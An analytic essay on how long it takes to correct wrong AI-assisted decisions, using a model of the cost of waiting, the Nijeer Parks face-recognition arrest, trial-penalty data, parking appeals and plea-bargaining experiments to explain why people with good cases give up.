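# When the correction of AI decisions comes too late

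## How a wrong AI decision gets corrected, and where the time goes

An AI decision is a decision about a person that an AI system makes, or that an official or company makes by relying on an AI system's output. For example, when a woman applies online for a bank loan, a model trained on past borrowers estimates how likely she is to repay, and the bank turns her down if the estimate falls below a cut-off. This is an AI decision whether the software sends the refusal itself or a clerk reads the score and follows it. The term excludes simpler automation, such as a program that applies a fixed rule of no loans to anyone under 21, and human decisions, such as when a loan officer reads the file and makes up her own mind.

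*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out formally the different ways the bank can get this wrong. Here y = 1 if the woman would in fact repay, p(x) is the true probability of repayment among people with her features x, and τ is the bank's cut-off. By its own standards the bank should lend when p(x) > τ, but it actually lends when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is whatever the bank has on file about her. So the model may estimate badly, or the file may contain a mistake. Even with a good model and a clean file, some people with p(x) below τ would have repaid (y = 1). If the bank refuses the woman a loan, nobody ever finds out whether she would have repaid, because she never gets the money.

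A correction channel is any way for a person to get a wrong decision reversed. The nearest is usually an internal appeal, where the organisation reconsiders its own decision. Human review is narrower, with a member of staff checking what the software produced. Outside the organisation, regulators and ombudsmen investigate complaints, and tribunals hear disputes over matters such as benefits or tax. The courts are a further step. Channels further from the organisation are generally more independent but take longer.

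People often misread the appeal rate and the overturn rate. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people contest, and the overturn rate is the share of contested decisions that are reversed. If an agency cuts 1,000 people's benefits, 50 of them appeal and 30 win, the appeal rate is 5% and the overturn rate is 60%. That 60% is not the agency's error rate, because nobody has checked the other 950 decisions, and the people who appealed may have had better cases than the rest, more free time, or a relative who is a lawyer.

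### Contesting a decision, or trying again

Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can contest it, by arguing that it was wrong and asking the decision-maker to reverse it, or seek recourse, by changing their situation to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain that contesting concerns a past decision, while recourse concerns a future one. In their example of a model that screens CVs, a rejected applicant might be told that one more internship would have got her an interview. That advice is useful if the model's assessment was correct, but if the model misread her CV, she would spend months making up for its mistake.

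Research on recourse is the more developed of the two fields, and some of it takes time into account. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) sets a maximum time for each person and removes the options that would take longer, because advice that someone can't complete in time doesn't help them. It also proposes testing whether recommendations stay fair under any fixed time limit. The same test would suit appeals well, since a five-month appeal doesn't help someone whose savings will last two months.

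Contesting a decision takes evidence, and some kinds are much quicker to get than others. Freiesleben and colleagues accept three as grounds for reversal: a wrong fact in the file, a relevant fact that the model left out, and conflicting predictions from other, equally well-supported models. A payslip can prove an income figure wrong in an afternoon. But the bank holds the evidence about rival models, so the applicant has to ask for it and wait.

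Evidence can also be strong enough to start a review but too weak to overturn the decision. For a decision to be contestable, Huang and Grote require only the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. That makes sense as a definition, but a person who meets it still has to wait for a review that may not change the decision.

### The five steps of time-to-remedy

Time-to-remedy runs from when a wrong decision takes effect until someone undoes its effects on the person or compensates her for them. It covers five steps: learning of the decision, filing a challenge, waiting, the ruling, and the ruling taking effect. An agency's published processing time may cover only part of one step.

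In an invented case, a claimant lives on a disability benefit of $800, paid every 30 days. A fraud-detection model mixes up her earnings with those of someone with a similar name, and a caseworker who trusts its score stops her benefit on day 0, a payday. The agency promises to decide appeals within 30 days.

| Step | What happens | Days | Ends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | The payment does not arrive; the letter with the reasons reaches her later | 10 | Day 10 |
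| Filing a challenge | She gets a statement from a former employer and sends in her appeal | 21 | Day 31 |
| Waiting | The agency asks for a bank statement, treats the file as complete on day 45 and only then starts its 30-day clock | 44 | Day 75 |
| The ruling | An appeals officer decides in her favour on day 75 and sends the written ruling a week later | 7 | Day 82 |
| The ruling taking effect | Payments resume on day 120 and the arrears arrive two weeks after that | 52 | Day 134 |

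The agency decided the appeal in 30 days, and its annual report will show that it met its target. The official count covers only those 30 of the 134 days. The claimant missed four payments, totaling $3,200, and was paid again on day 120, five months after the previous payment.

Shortening that period may not help her either. Suppose the payments office closes its list two weeks before each payday, so a ruling has to go out by day 76 to take effect on the day 90 payday. If the agency had taken 25 days instead of 30, the ruling would have gone out on day 77 and she would have gained nothing. If it had taken 15 days, the ruling would have gone out on day 67 and her wait would have been 30 days shorter, with payments resuming on day 90 and the arrears coming on day 104.

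Interim protection is a rule or order that suspends a decision, or keeps payments or care going, until someone rules on the challenge. If it had begun when she filed on day 31, she would have missed two payments instead of four, however slow the agency was. It would not have covered the month before she filed.

All of this applies only to damage that money can repair. If her landlord evicts her on day 100, the arrears paid on day 134 restore the $3,200 but not the flat. Losing the flat would then be irreversible harm, meaning harm that a later reversal or payment cannot undo, so its time-to-remedy would have no end.

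### Speed is a separate question from accuracy

Discussions of automated decisions mostly concern data, accuracy and fairness, but Susser (2022) argues in *Decision Time* that speed deserves its own analysis. He divides it into four dimensions. Duration is how long a decision takes. Timing is when the system steps in, especially whether it acts before an event, as when a bank halts a suspicious payment, or afterwards. Frequency is how often the system judges people; a credit score that used to change about once a month can now change constantly. Lived time is how people experience all this, including whether they have time to understand a decision and contest it. Susser says his remarks on lived time are speculative.

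Speed and accuracy affect each other. A moderation filter that immediately removes an apparent death threat acts before the next few posts show that it was about a surprise party. But speed would matter even if accuracy stayed fixed. Leaving aside errors that are never corrected, the total time people spend under wrong decisions is the number of decisions times the error rate times the average time-to-remedy. An agency that makes 10,000 decisions, gets 2% of them wrong and takes 134 days to correct each one leaves people with 26,800 days of wrong decisions. If it then buys a better model that halves its errors, but cuts its appeals staff so far that corrections take three times as long, the total rises to 40,200 days even though the error rate has fallen to 1%.

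Susser calls a similar problem "displacement", where a faster first decision can shift the burden of dealing with errors to a later appeals process. He thinks this happened with automated content moderation. The tools made many mistakes, users demanded a way to contest them, and the platforms had to build slow and complicated appeals processes. He also cites Virginia Eubanks's account of Indiana's automated welfare enrolment, where the contract made call-centre response time, but not the accuracy of decisions, a key measure of performance.

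Susser draws on the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 reporting about Facebook's XCheck programme, which gave some users a slower, more careful review. Posts by politicians and celebrities went to better-trained staff before the company decided whether to remove them, which in effect protected those posts in the interim. Ordinary users' posts went through the quick system.

Speed can also help. Susser points out that software that searches legal documents quickly could bring trials forward, and the same kind of tool might shorten the waiting step of an appeal. His paper is conceptual, and although it gives good reasons to measure time, it contains no measurements.

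### What research on contestability asks for

Contestability is the usual academic word for people's ability to challenge an algorithmic decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed public submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework and found that most of them pictured an appeal after the decision had been made. They wanted notice of the decision, an explanation that could supply grounds for a challenge, and a process people could actually use. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) similarly asks for accessible channels, an impartial review and effective remedies. It adds that deadlines for review should be public and short, and that silence should not count as a refusal. But it doesn't give a number of days, and an agency and a claimant would disagree about what "short" means.

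*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways in which contestation fails: the person gets no reasons, gets reasons without the evidence to test them, has evidence but nowhere to take it, reaches a forum with no clear standards, or wins a challenge that changes nothing. The list does not include a remedy that comes too late, such as after the person has lost their house. Stewart also coded 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions, and counted a settlement of $50,000 or more or a judgment for the plaintiff as a success, however many years it took.

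Stewart's data still give some indication of delay, because 48 of the 168 cases were unresolved. These included 17 of the 28 cases in which the challengers had no access to evidence about the system, and 31 of the 140 in which they had at least partial access. Stewart suggests that fights over evidence may cause delay. That is plausible, but the data cover cases that reached litigation or a regulator, and the harder cases may involve more secrecy and also take longer for other reasons.

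Official assessments can also overlook the harm done by delay. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the Canadian government's assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The system, a machine-learned decision tree, can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only officers can refuse an application, and they do not see the system's analysis. The assessment rated the overall impact "moderate", a level meant for reversible effects. On Reddit, one applicant reported that the posted processing time had gone from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant, due in November, and trying to get her parents a visa after an earlier refusal. Even if a refusal like that is reversed, the approval may come after the birth, and the word "reversible" does not account for that. The posts are not a representative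 sample, and they do not show that the sorting system caused any of the delays.

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, reconstructed timelines for 43 public disputes and found that institutions use delay as a tactic, by making exceptions for individual plaintiffs or by continuing a practice while they appeal a fine. Four disputes ended within the year they began, including the one over the algorithm that graded British A-level students in 2020. At the other extreme, a fourteen-year dispute concerns a formula, simpler than a modern AI system, that Idaho used to set budgets for disabled people's care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The plaintiffs won a court order to replace the formula in 2017, but the state had still not fully put the replacement in place when Pi and colleagues wrote. These are famous cases about whole systems,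 so they are a poor guide to how long one person's appeal takes. The Idaho case does show that putting a ruling into effect can take longer than all the earlier steps.

Another approach is to treat the wait as something an institution designs. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studies access to SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and reports doubts among legal scholars that after-the-fact appeals can protect people in a programme of that size. It treats timeliness as part of how the whole system performs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) separates the right to submit a case from the right to a timely decision, and proposes a cap on the backlog so that an institution can commit to a date for every case it admits. This is a good idea, but people kept out by the cap still have to wait, and they have no date for a decision.

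### Why criminal courts are useful evidence

Very little of this shows how waiting affects whether a person keeps fighting or gives in. The best evidence comes from American criminal courts, which are human processes but contain the same parts in an extreme form.

A defendant who pleads guilty admits guilt in court, often in return for a lighter charge or sentence, and the case ends without a trial. This may be a fair bargain for someone who committed the crime. But an innocent person who pleads guilty is like someone who never appeals a wrong decision, except that they also get a criminal conviction.

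Pretrial detention means holding an accused person in jail before the court has decided the case. The months of waiting do more harm to defendants in jail, because they usually cannot keep jobs that they might have kept if they were at home.

The trial penalty is the gap between the sentence offered for a guilty plea and the sentence a defendant can expect after losing at trial. If the offer is six months and the likely sentence after losing is three years, the trial penalty is two and a half years. It is one example of a penalty for contesting, which is any extra loss a person risks by challenging a decision instead of accepting it. A claimant also faces such a penalty if losing her appeal would mean repaying the benefits she received while it was pending.

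In some large American cities, the judge who sets bail is more or less whoever is on duty, and some judges detain far more people than others. Whether very similar defendants wait in jail or at home is therefore largely luck. This makes the courts useful to researchers, who can compare what the defendants do next and have found that detention produces more guilty pleas. Jail is much worse than a missed benefit payment, so the effect will not be the same size for an insurance appeal or a suspended account, though it might run in the same direction.

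AI appeal systems have rarely offered anything comparable. An agency's records may show that people who waited longer gave up more often, but those people may also have been poorer, sicker, or less sure of their case. To separate the causes, the agency would have to choose at random who waits longer, or who keeps their payments while they wait, and then record who drops out.

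## Why people with a good case give up: the cost of waiting and the penalty for losing

Someone who gets a wrong decision can accept it or contest it, and having a good case does not settle which is better. Let S be the cost of accepting now. Contesting costs w for each day of waiting, over T days, plus a loss L if the challenge fails, which happens with probability p. If all of these are in the same unit, such as dollars or years in prison, contesting costs wT + pL on average. A person who wants to keep her expected loss as low as possible therefore accepts when

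S < wT + pL

and the longest wait worth bearing, in days, is

(S − pL) / w

Suppose a camera misreads a number plate and a city tows the wrong man's car. He can pay $300 and drive it away today, which closes the case, or leave it in the pound until a hearing, which costs him $25 a day in fares and lost work. If he is certain to win, waiting makes financial sense for up to 12 days ($300/$25). If he has a 20% chance of losing and would then owe $600, his expected penalty is $120, and the limit falls to about 7 days (($300 − $120)/$25).

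So delay alone can make a strong case not worth pursuing. Better evidence lowers p, but even if he could prove everything and p were zero, he would do better to pay than to wait 13 days. A short delay is enough when the sums are small. If the two sums were $3,000 and $6,000, with the same 20% risk and $25 a day, he could wait 72 days before paying became the better choice.

The daily cost also differs from person to person. A neighbour with a second car might lose nothing by waiting, while a courier who earns $150 a day with his car is better off giving up if the hearing is more than two days away. A long queue therefore leads the people who lose most by waiting to give up, however strong their cases are. One way to avoid this is to let people pay first and dispute the charge later. In Britain, according to the consumer site MoneySavingExpert, drivers have to pay to get a towed car back but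 can still challenge the charge afterwards.

Malcolm Feeley made the classic version of this argument in *The Process Is the Punishment*, a study of a lower criminal court in New Haven, Connecticut. He argued that for people facing minor charges, lost wages, lawyers' fees and repeated trips to court are often a heavier burden than the sentence. In the formula, wT is then larger than S, and it falls on the innocent as well as the guilty. *The Trial Penalty in Connecticut* (2026), a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), takes up his idea and suggests that researchers count time in custody before trial as part of the punishment.

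### The Nijeer Parks case

On 26 January 2019 a man stole snacks from a hotel gift shop in Woodbridge, New Jersey. When two police officers confronted him, he gave them a fake Tennessee driving licence, then ran to a rental car, hit a police car and got away. According to Dillon Reisman, a lawyer at the New Jersey branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a detective photographed the licence with his phone and emailed the picture to an investigator in New York State, who cropped it, altered it to make it clearer and ran it through face-recognition software. The software returned one possible match, Nijeer Parks, and within half an hour the detective had replied "that's him".

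Parks lived 30 miles away and worked in a grocery store. The police also had the thief's fingerprints, his sneaker and a water bottle with his DNA on it. The State Police print a warning on their request form that a match is only a lead and does not justify an arrest. The detective applied for a warrant anyway, and a judge signed it. People took every formal step, but they relied on the software's match, so this was an AI decision.

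When Parks heard that the police were looking for him, he went to the station to clear his name, and officers arrested him. He spent 10 days in jail, or 11 by CNN's account. *Another Arrest, and Jail Time, Due to a Bad Facial Recognition Match* (Hill, 2020) reports that a second automated tool, much simpler than face recognition, contributed to his detention. New Jersey scores defendants with a risk formula, and Parks's two old drug convictions made his score too high for release after the first hearing.

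The prosecutor's office then offered Parks six years in prison if he pleaded guilty, and he would have to serve at least 85% of it, according to the NJ.com article *He spent 10 days in jail* (2020). Parks said the prosecutor meant to ask for 20 years or more if he went to trial.

Suppose a defendant faces 6 years in prison (S) if he pleads guilty and 20 years (L) if he is convicted at trial. With no cost of waiting, pleading guilty is the better bet when his chance of conviction, p, is above 30%, because 20p is then more than 6. If the legal fees, court dates and months of worry are as bad as one year in prison, 6 must be compared with 1 + 20p, and the threshold falls to 25%. An innocent man who thinks he has a 72% chance of acquittal, and so a 28% chance of conviction, should then plead guilty, though without the cost of waiting he should have gone to trial.

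The result depends heavily on L. Parks told Hill that he expected ten years if he lost. This is compatible with the other figure, because a judge can give a shorter sentence than the prosecutor asks for. If L is ten years, the thresholds are 60% and 50%, and an innocent man has much more reason to fight.

Parks also had little information for judging his chances. He could show that he had been sending money through Western Union in another town at the time of the theft. But CNN reports that he learned what the evidence against him was only after he left jail, and two years later he and his lawyer still did not know which photo of him the software had matched. New Jersey's Supreme Court has since ruled in *State v. Miles* that defendants must generally get basic information about the face-recognition system used against them, The Jersey Vindicator reports.

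Parks talked the offer over with his family and almost took it. Instead, he and his fiancée spent their savings on a lawyer, who cost $7,500 according to NJ.com and about $5,000 according to Hill. After several hearings, the judge pressed the prosecutors for evidence beyond the match, and Parks told the court he was willing to go to trial. The prosecutors dropped the charges in November 2019, about nine months after his arrest.

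He told CNN that nobody had apologised and that the sight of police still shook him. He sued, and in January 2024, almost five years after the arrest, the ACLU was still arguing that the court should not end his suit before trial (*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2024).

Parks was out of jail after ten days, had savings, and had kept a picture of his Western Union receipt. Someone without these advantages might well have accepted the six-year plea offer, and the match would then have been recorded as identifying a guilty man.

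### How large the trial penalty is

When waiting costs nothing, pleading guilty gives a shorter expected sentence than going to trial if the chance of conviction is higher than the sentence on offer divided by the sentence after trial. If the sentence after trial is one and a half times the offer, that threshold is 67%. If it is three times the offer, the threshold is 33%, and if it is ten times, 10%.

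NACDL's *The Trial Penalty* reports that federal sentences after trial are roughly three times as long as those after a plea for the same crime, and sometimes eight or ten times as long. An American Bar Association (ABA) task force that included prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers reported in 2023 that defendants who plead guilty get seven years less on average, according to ABA Journal's *Plea bargaining reform urged by ABA task force in new report*. The task force also found that about 98% of convictions came from guilty pleas.

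NACDL's Connecticut report has a lower ratio and a better method. The state's public defenders asked trial lawyers for the best plea offer and the final sentence in each case that went to a verdict between 2015 and 2020, and researchers at the University of Connecticut compared the two. Of 138 people convicted at trial, 85 (62%) got a longer sentence than the best offer, by a median of nine years. The other 53 got the same or less. The average sentence was 21.6 years and the average offer was 14.5, a ratio of 1.5.

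Another 26 defendants were acquitted. If an acquittal counts as zero years, the report's figures give an average outcome of 18.1 years across all 164 trials, compared with an average offer of 14. Defendants who went to trial therefore received about four more years on average than they had been offered. The report gives 6.5 years, but it counts an acquittal as no different from the offer, even though a defendant who turns down 14 years and is acquitted avoids 14 years in prison.

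These estimates differ partly because they compare different things. The federal ratio compares people who went to trial with people who pleaded guilty, and those who went to trial may have committed worse versions of the same crime. Comparing the offer and the sentence within one case avoids that problem.

Selection still affects the measured gap between plea offers and trial sentences, because defendants choose whether to go to trial. A man offered one year who would likely get twenty at trial will usually take the offer. Nobody then learns what a court would have given him, so his very large trial penalty never enters the data, which makes the measured gap too small. But prosecutors also make generous offers when their evidence is weak, and weak evidence tempts defendants to go to trial. Those who then lose have unusually large gaps, which makes the measured gap too large. It isn't clear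 which effect is bigger.

Charge bargaining, where the prosecutor offers a lesser charge with or without a shorter sentence, also makes the penalty for losing at trial harder to measure. NACDL describes a Connecticut man it calls Robert, who was charged with burglary and driving under the influence. Prosecutors offered him five months in jail and were willing to replace the burglary charge with a minor theft charge that carried no punishment. Robert was looking for work and worried that a new conviction would hurt his chances, so he went to trial. He lost, and the court sent him to jail for nine months. A study that compares people convicted of the same offence would have counted him among petty thieves if he had accepted the offer and among burglars if he had not, so it would have missed much of what the offer was worth.

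The Connecticut sample is also small, because 436 of the 704 cases that lawyers submitted lacked the necessary details of the offer or the outcome. The researchers say they coded sentences of under a year as zero, so the results are least informative about minor charges, where the wait matters most. The ratio of 1.5 is probably the best available figure for serious cases in one small state, but applying it to Parks or to a federal drug case would be a mistake.

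### Penalty or discount

Prosecutors reject the term "trial penalty". The National District Attorneys Association's *Response to the American Bar Association's 2023 Plea Bargain Task Force Report* (2023) argues that a plea is often a form of leniency, and that it gives defendants certainty, ends the case for victims, and spares courts more trials than they could handle. Cully Stimson of the Heritage Foundation, a former prosecutor, told NPR that many defendants are guilty and use a plea to get a shorter sentence. He calls the arrangement a "trial privilege", according to a summary by the National Criminal Justice Association.

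This is reasonable for a guilty defendant. If ten years is the right sentence for a robbery, someone who admits it and spares the victim from testifying can fairly get seven. The ABA task force accepted that pleas save time and money and did not propose abolishing them. But the right sentence for an innocent defendant is zero, so seven years is not a discount for him, and he faces the same S and L whatever people call the gap between them.

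A discount can harm innocent defendants because nothing in the formula implies that they will reliably turn it down. The prosecutors' association says that the largest gaps often arise where the state's case was weak, for instance because a key witness had disappeared, and sees this as a sign of the defendant's bargaining power. A weak case does force the prosecutor to offer a larger discount. But if the chance of conviction is 10% and the likely sentence is 20 years, any offer below two years is better than going to trial, even with no cost of waiting. A prosecutor who can adjust the offer can therefore make pleading guilty the better choice in almost any case, including weak ones, where defendants are more likely to be innocent.

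There is evidence that innocent people take such offers. Connecticut Public's *The vast majority of criminal cases end in plea bargains* reports that the Innocence Project's database of exonerations includes dozens of people who falsely pleaded guilty. This count doesn't show how often this happens, because someone who pleads guilty and serves a short sentence seldom has the means to prove his innocence later.

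The association also argues that judges alone decide the sentence. That argument is weaker where the law sets a mandatory minimum, because the prosecutor's choice of charge then fixes the lowest sentence a judge can give. According to Fair and Just Prosecution's *Why FJP Supports the Right to Trial Act (2026)*, the Right to Trial Act, a 2026 bill, would require federal judges to consider the plea offers made in a case and let them go below a mandatory minimum that would punish someone for choosing a trial. In the formula, this would lower L and leave the prosecutor free to offer a discount.

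### Parking charges and phone cameras

People face the same choice even when prison is not at stake. In England and Wales, a driver who gets a council penalty charge for parking or driving in a bus lane can first object to the council and then appeal to an independent tribunal. These decisions are made by people or simple automation, not AI. Councils usually halve the charge for prompt payment. *Tough Luck or Rough Justice?* (Raine, 2016) quotes one council's letter to a driver whose objection had failed. The driver could pay £30 within 14 days or appeal, with the charge at the original £60.

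Here S is £30 and L is £60, so paying is the better bet if the chance of losing is above 50%. If the driver values the time an appeal takes at £10, the threshold drops to 33%, and even someone with a 60% chance of winning is better off paying. Payment isn't due until the tribunal has ruled, so waiting costs little, and the main deterrent to appealing is losing the discount.

For *To Appeal or Not To Appeal?*, Raine, Snow and Dunstan asked drivers in 2016 why they had not appealed after the council rejected their objections. From a list of reasons, 42.9% ticked that they didn't want to risk losing the discount, and 32.1% that an appeal would take too long. Half believed that the tribunal would back the council, which is a high estimate of p in the formula. One driver who knew about the tribunal "didn't want to risk having to pay the full amount". But 42.9% also accepted the council's evidence,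 so by no means all of these drivers had a good case. The percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that as few as 28 people answered, so they are better evidence of what motives drivers had than of how common each motive was.

The formula also leaves out whether people know they can still appeal, and a shorter wait doesn't help those who think the case is over. In the study, more than half of those who did not appeal could not recall seeing the information about the tribunal in the council's letter, where it often came on the second page or later, after the instructions for paying. The tribunal had just introduced an online system that made appeals quicker, and many people expected far more appeals as a result, but the number fell slightly. One explanation Raine and colleagues considered is that councils had stopped enclosing a separate appeal form.

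Few people appeal. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Appeal Statistics Report 2017 2018* (2020) puts the appeal rate at 0.23% of charges, excluding two toll schemes. Most of the drivers who didn't appeal may have been in the wrong, so the figure can't show how many gave up a good case.

The British government suspected that the discount was putting people off appealing. *Windsor & Maidenhead offers 25% discount to drivers who lose PCN appeals* (Moran, 2016) describes a trial in which drivers who lost at the tribunal still got a quarter off. On a £70 charge, a driver could pay £35 at once or risk £52.50 instead of £70, so appealing would cost less on average if the chance of losing was below 67%, rather than below 50%. Councils did not generally adopt this discount, and the Traffic Penalty Tribunal now tells drivers on its website that they must pay in full if they lose.

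Police in the Netherlands use an AI camera system called Monocam to detect drivers holding phones, and an officer checks each picture before a fine goes out. The system flagged Tim Hanssen, who works with AI, when he was scratching his head, and the officer approved a fine of €380. The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* (2024) reports that he appealed and that a ruling could take up to 26 weeks.

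Even if Hanssen was certain to win, a 26-week appeal was worth it only if it cost him less than €380, or about €2 a day. Appealing a fine mostly takes effort and worry, which many people would value at less than that. But he could not be certain of winning, because one person had already looked at the photo and seen a phone. Getting evidence also takes time. CJIB, the Dutch agency that collects fines, sends the photo of an offence by ordinary mail on request, and warns that asking for information does not extend the deadline for paying or appealing.

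Higher fines make an appeal more worthwhile, and the Dutch fine has risen. It was €430 in 2025, and prosecutors expected new cameras that run day and night to increase the number of fines significantly, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported. That July, a woman who had just had a wisdom tooth removed received a €439 bill after a camera misidentified the ice pack on her cheek as a phone, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025).

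### When the comparison with guilty pleas holds

The comparison holds only if giving up ends a loss that contesting would prolong. A defendant who pleads guilty may get out of jail that day, and the owner of the towed car gets it back by giving up. The benefit claimant, however, loses $800 a month whether she appeals or not. Those missed payments do her serious harm, but they don't belong in w and give her no reason to drop the appeal. She has a reason to drop it only if that gets her something sooner, such as a small settlement or the chance to file a new application, which the agency won't accept while the appeal is open.

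Losing must also leave a person worse off than accepting the decision. If a failed appeal leaves her where she started (L = S), she should contest whenever (1 − p)S is greater than wT. With $300 at stake and a 70% chance of winning, an appeal is worth up to $210 of waiting and effort. Many internal appeals carry no penalty for losing, so results from criminal courts will overstate how readily people abandon them, unless the wait is very costly.

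The person also has to know that there is a choice, and have some idea of p and T. Many of the English drivers did not. Even people who know the odds may not just minimise their expected loss. Someone who can't risk a disaster will settle sooner than the formula predicts, and someone who can't bear to confess to something she didn't do will hold out longer. A lasting record matters too. MoneySavingExpert warns drivers that paying a parking charge counts as admitting liability, though such an admission matters far less than a criminal conviction.

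Finally, a prosecutor can adjust the offer to the strength of the case, whereas a 50% discount is the same for everyone. Most automated systems don't negotiate, so they can't offer better terms to people with the strongest cases to get them to drop their challenges.

A university could easily meet all of these conditions. Suppose an AI-writing detector flags a student's essay in May. If she admits to cheating, her tutor will give her a zero for the essay and she will graduate in June. If she denies it, she can't graduate until after a hearing in September, and she will be suspended for a year if she loses. Even if she wins, she may lose a job offer over the summer. If the university let her graduate in June while the case was open, and gave her the same zero if she lost, she would have little reason to confess to something she hadn't done.

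## What detention does to the decision to plead guilty

The American psychologist Vanessa Edkins and law professor Lucian Dervan have put real students in nearly this position to find out how often innocent people accept a plea deal. Researchers can't learn this from court records, because nobody knows for certain which defendants are innocent. In an experiment, they can arrange who breaks the rules.

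Edkins and Dervan, in *Pleading Innocents* (2013), recruited 82 students for what looked like a study of logic problems, and kept the results of 76. Each student worked beside another who was secretly helping the researchers. The pair solved three problems together and then had to solve three more alone. In half the sessions the helper asked for answers to the second set, and nearly every student gave them; in the other half the helper didn't ask. An experimenter who did not know which had happened then told every student that the pair had given the same wrong answers, that there was less than a 4% chance of this, and that the professor might treat it as dishonesty.

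The student could sign an admission and lose the research credit she had come for. If she refused, her case would go to a review board, which supposedly found 80–90% of students guilty. If the board found her guilty, she would lose the credit and also have to take ethics training. Of the 37 students who had cheated, 33 (89%) signed, as did 22 (56%) of the 39 who had not. Edkins and Dervan also described these 76 students in a longer law journal article, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

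The threatened training was either nine hours of ethics seminars or a semester-long course with a paper. Among innocent students, 11 of the 21 who faced the seminars took the deal, as did 11 of the 18 who faced the course, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Edkins and Dervan suspect that students wanted to avoid the board itself, whichever training they faced. The 85% risk of losing that the researchers quoted would also have pushed students toward the deal in both groups. At those odds, taking the deal was the better choice for anyone who minded the training more than about a fifth as much as losing the credit, and students probably minded even the nine hours of seminars that much.

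Students' beliefs about their chances seem to have mattered more. In a small pilot, 9 of 28 innocent students (32%) took the deal and the rest chose the board. The researchers thought the students were too optimistic, which is one reason they quoted a conviction rate in the main experiment. There, 56% of innocent students took the deal, though other things may also have differed between the two studies.

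Advice can matter even more. *Victims of Coercive Plea Bargaining* (2023), by Dervan, Edkins and Johnson, describes a later version of the experiment in which Kelsey Henderson and Lora Levett gave some participants an adviser. With no adviser, 35% of innocent participants pleaded guilty. The figure was 58% when the adviser recommended the deal, 47% when the adviser only explained the options, and 4% when the adviser recommended fighting. The rate varies so much with the set-up that neither this 35% nor the earlier 56% is an estimate of how many innocent defendants plead guilty in court.

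These students risked losing some credit and having to take a dull course, and none of them was detained. The experiments show that innocent people often admit guilt to end the matter quickly, but they do not measure what detention adds.

### Adding jail to the experiment

*Freedom Now or a Future Later* (Edkins and Dervan, 2018) used imaginary cases, because researchers can't jail innocent people to see whether they plead guilty. Participants read about a student facing a drug charge, a nurse accused of assault, and an unemployed person with two children accused of breaking and entering, and chose between a plea deal and a trial. Across two experiments, the researchers varied whether the defendant was guilty, whether the defendant was in jail, and whether participants were told about the later consequences of a conviction.

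Guilty people were much more likely than innocent people to take the plea deal. Detention also led more people to plead guilty, especially the innocent, whose rate of guilty pleas tripled according to Dervan and colleagues. Warnings about later consequences generally did not deter people from pleading guilty. Edkins and Dervan attribute this to people giving little weight to a distant loss when they could be free today.

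It is hard to know how closely imagined decisions match real ones. Someone imagining detention isn't afraid of other inmates or worried about who will collect the children, so real detention could push more people to plead guilty. But an imagined criminal record has no consequences either, so participants may have pleaded guilty too readily. Earlier research doesn't settle which error is larger. Edkins and Dervan recount a 1978 study in which Gregory, Mowen and Linder found that 18% of students who imagined being innocent took a deal, while none of eight innocent students did so when the accusation seemed real. In Edkins and Dervan's own experiment with a real accusation, 56% of innocent students took a deal. The tripling is therefore reasonable evidence that detention makes innocent people plead guilty more often, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

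### How chance at the bail hearing helps researchers

Defendants in real courts face real consequences, but judges don't choose at random whom to detain, so detained and released defendants may differ in other ways. A meta-analysis by St. Louis, which the Council on Criminal Justice (2023) summarises, found that the odds of pleading guilty were 104% higher for people in jail than for people awaiting trial at home. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of released defendants plead guilty, doubling the odds means that about 67% of detained defendants do.

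A gap like that could exist even if detention had no effect. Judges tend to hold people with longer records and more serious charges, and a defendant who can't afford bail probably can't afford a good lawyer. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, but court files seldom record how strong the evidence was. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) mentions an often-cited analysis in which low-risk defendants held until the end of their case were 5.41 times as likely to be convicted and sent to jail as those released. The analysis sorted offences into only eight broad groups, so it may well have compared quite different cases.

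Stevenson's solution relies on how Philadelphia sets bail. After an arrest, a magistrate holds a video hearing, usually lasting a minute or two, and decides how much the defendant must promise to pay if he fails to turn up in court. The defendant can get out by paying a tenth of that sum. A fixed grid recommends a range of bail for each case, but the magistrate makes the decision, and magistrates follow the grid only about half the time.

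Six magistrates share the work on a rotating schedule, so over the years each sees nearly the same mix of defendants. But they treat defendants very differently. For example, someone accused of shoplifting is 30 percentage points more likely to stay in jail under the magistrate who is strictest on shoplifting than under the most lenient one.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a strict and a lenient magistrate each see 1,000 defendants. The strict one detains 500 and the lenient one 300. Later, 480 of the strict magistrate's defendants plead guilty and 460 of the lenient one's. The two groups were alike to begin with, so the 20 extra pleas must come from the 200 extra people in jail:

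effect of detention = (difference in plea rates) / (difference in detention rates) = 2 points / 20 points = 10 percentage points

So detention makes those 200 people 10 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. The other 800 don't affect the calculation, because either magistrate would have made the same decision about whether to detain them.

This works only if the magistrate affects the outcome through detention alone. That assumption is reasonable in Philadelphia because the magistrate does little else of substance, and the magistrates' schedule is unrelated to that of the judges and lawyers who handle the case later. The magistrate may still have a small separate effect through defendants' finances. Higher bail takes more money from people who pay it, and the city keeps 30% of their deposit even if they are acquitted, so some will have less to spend on a lawyer.

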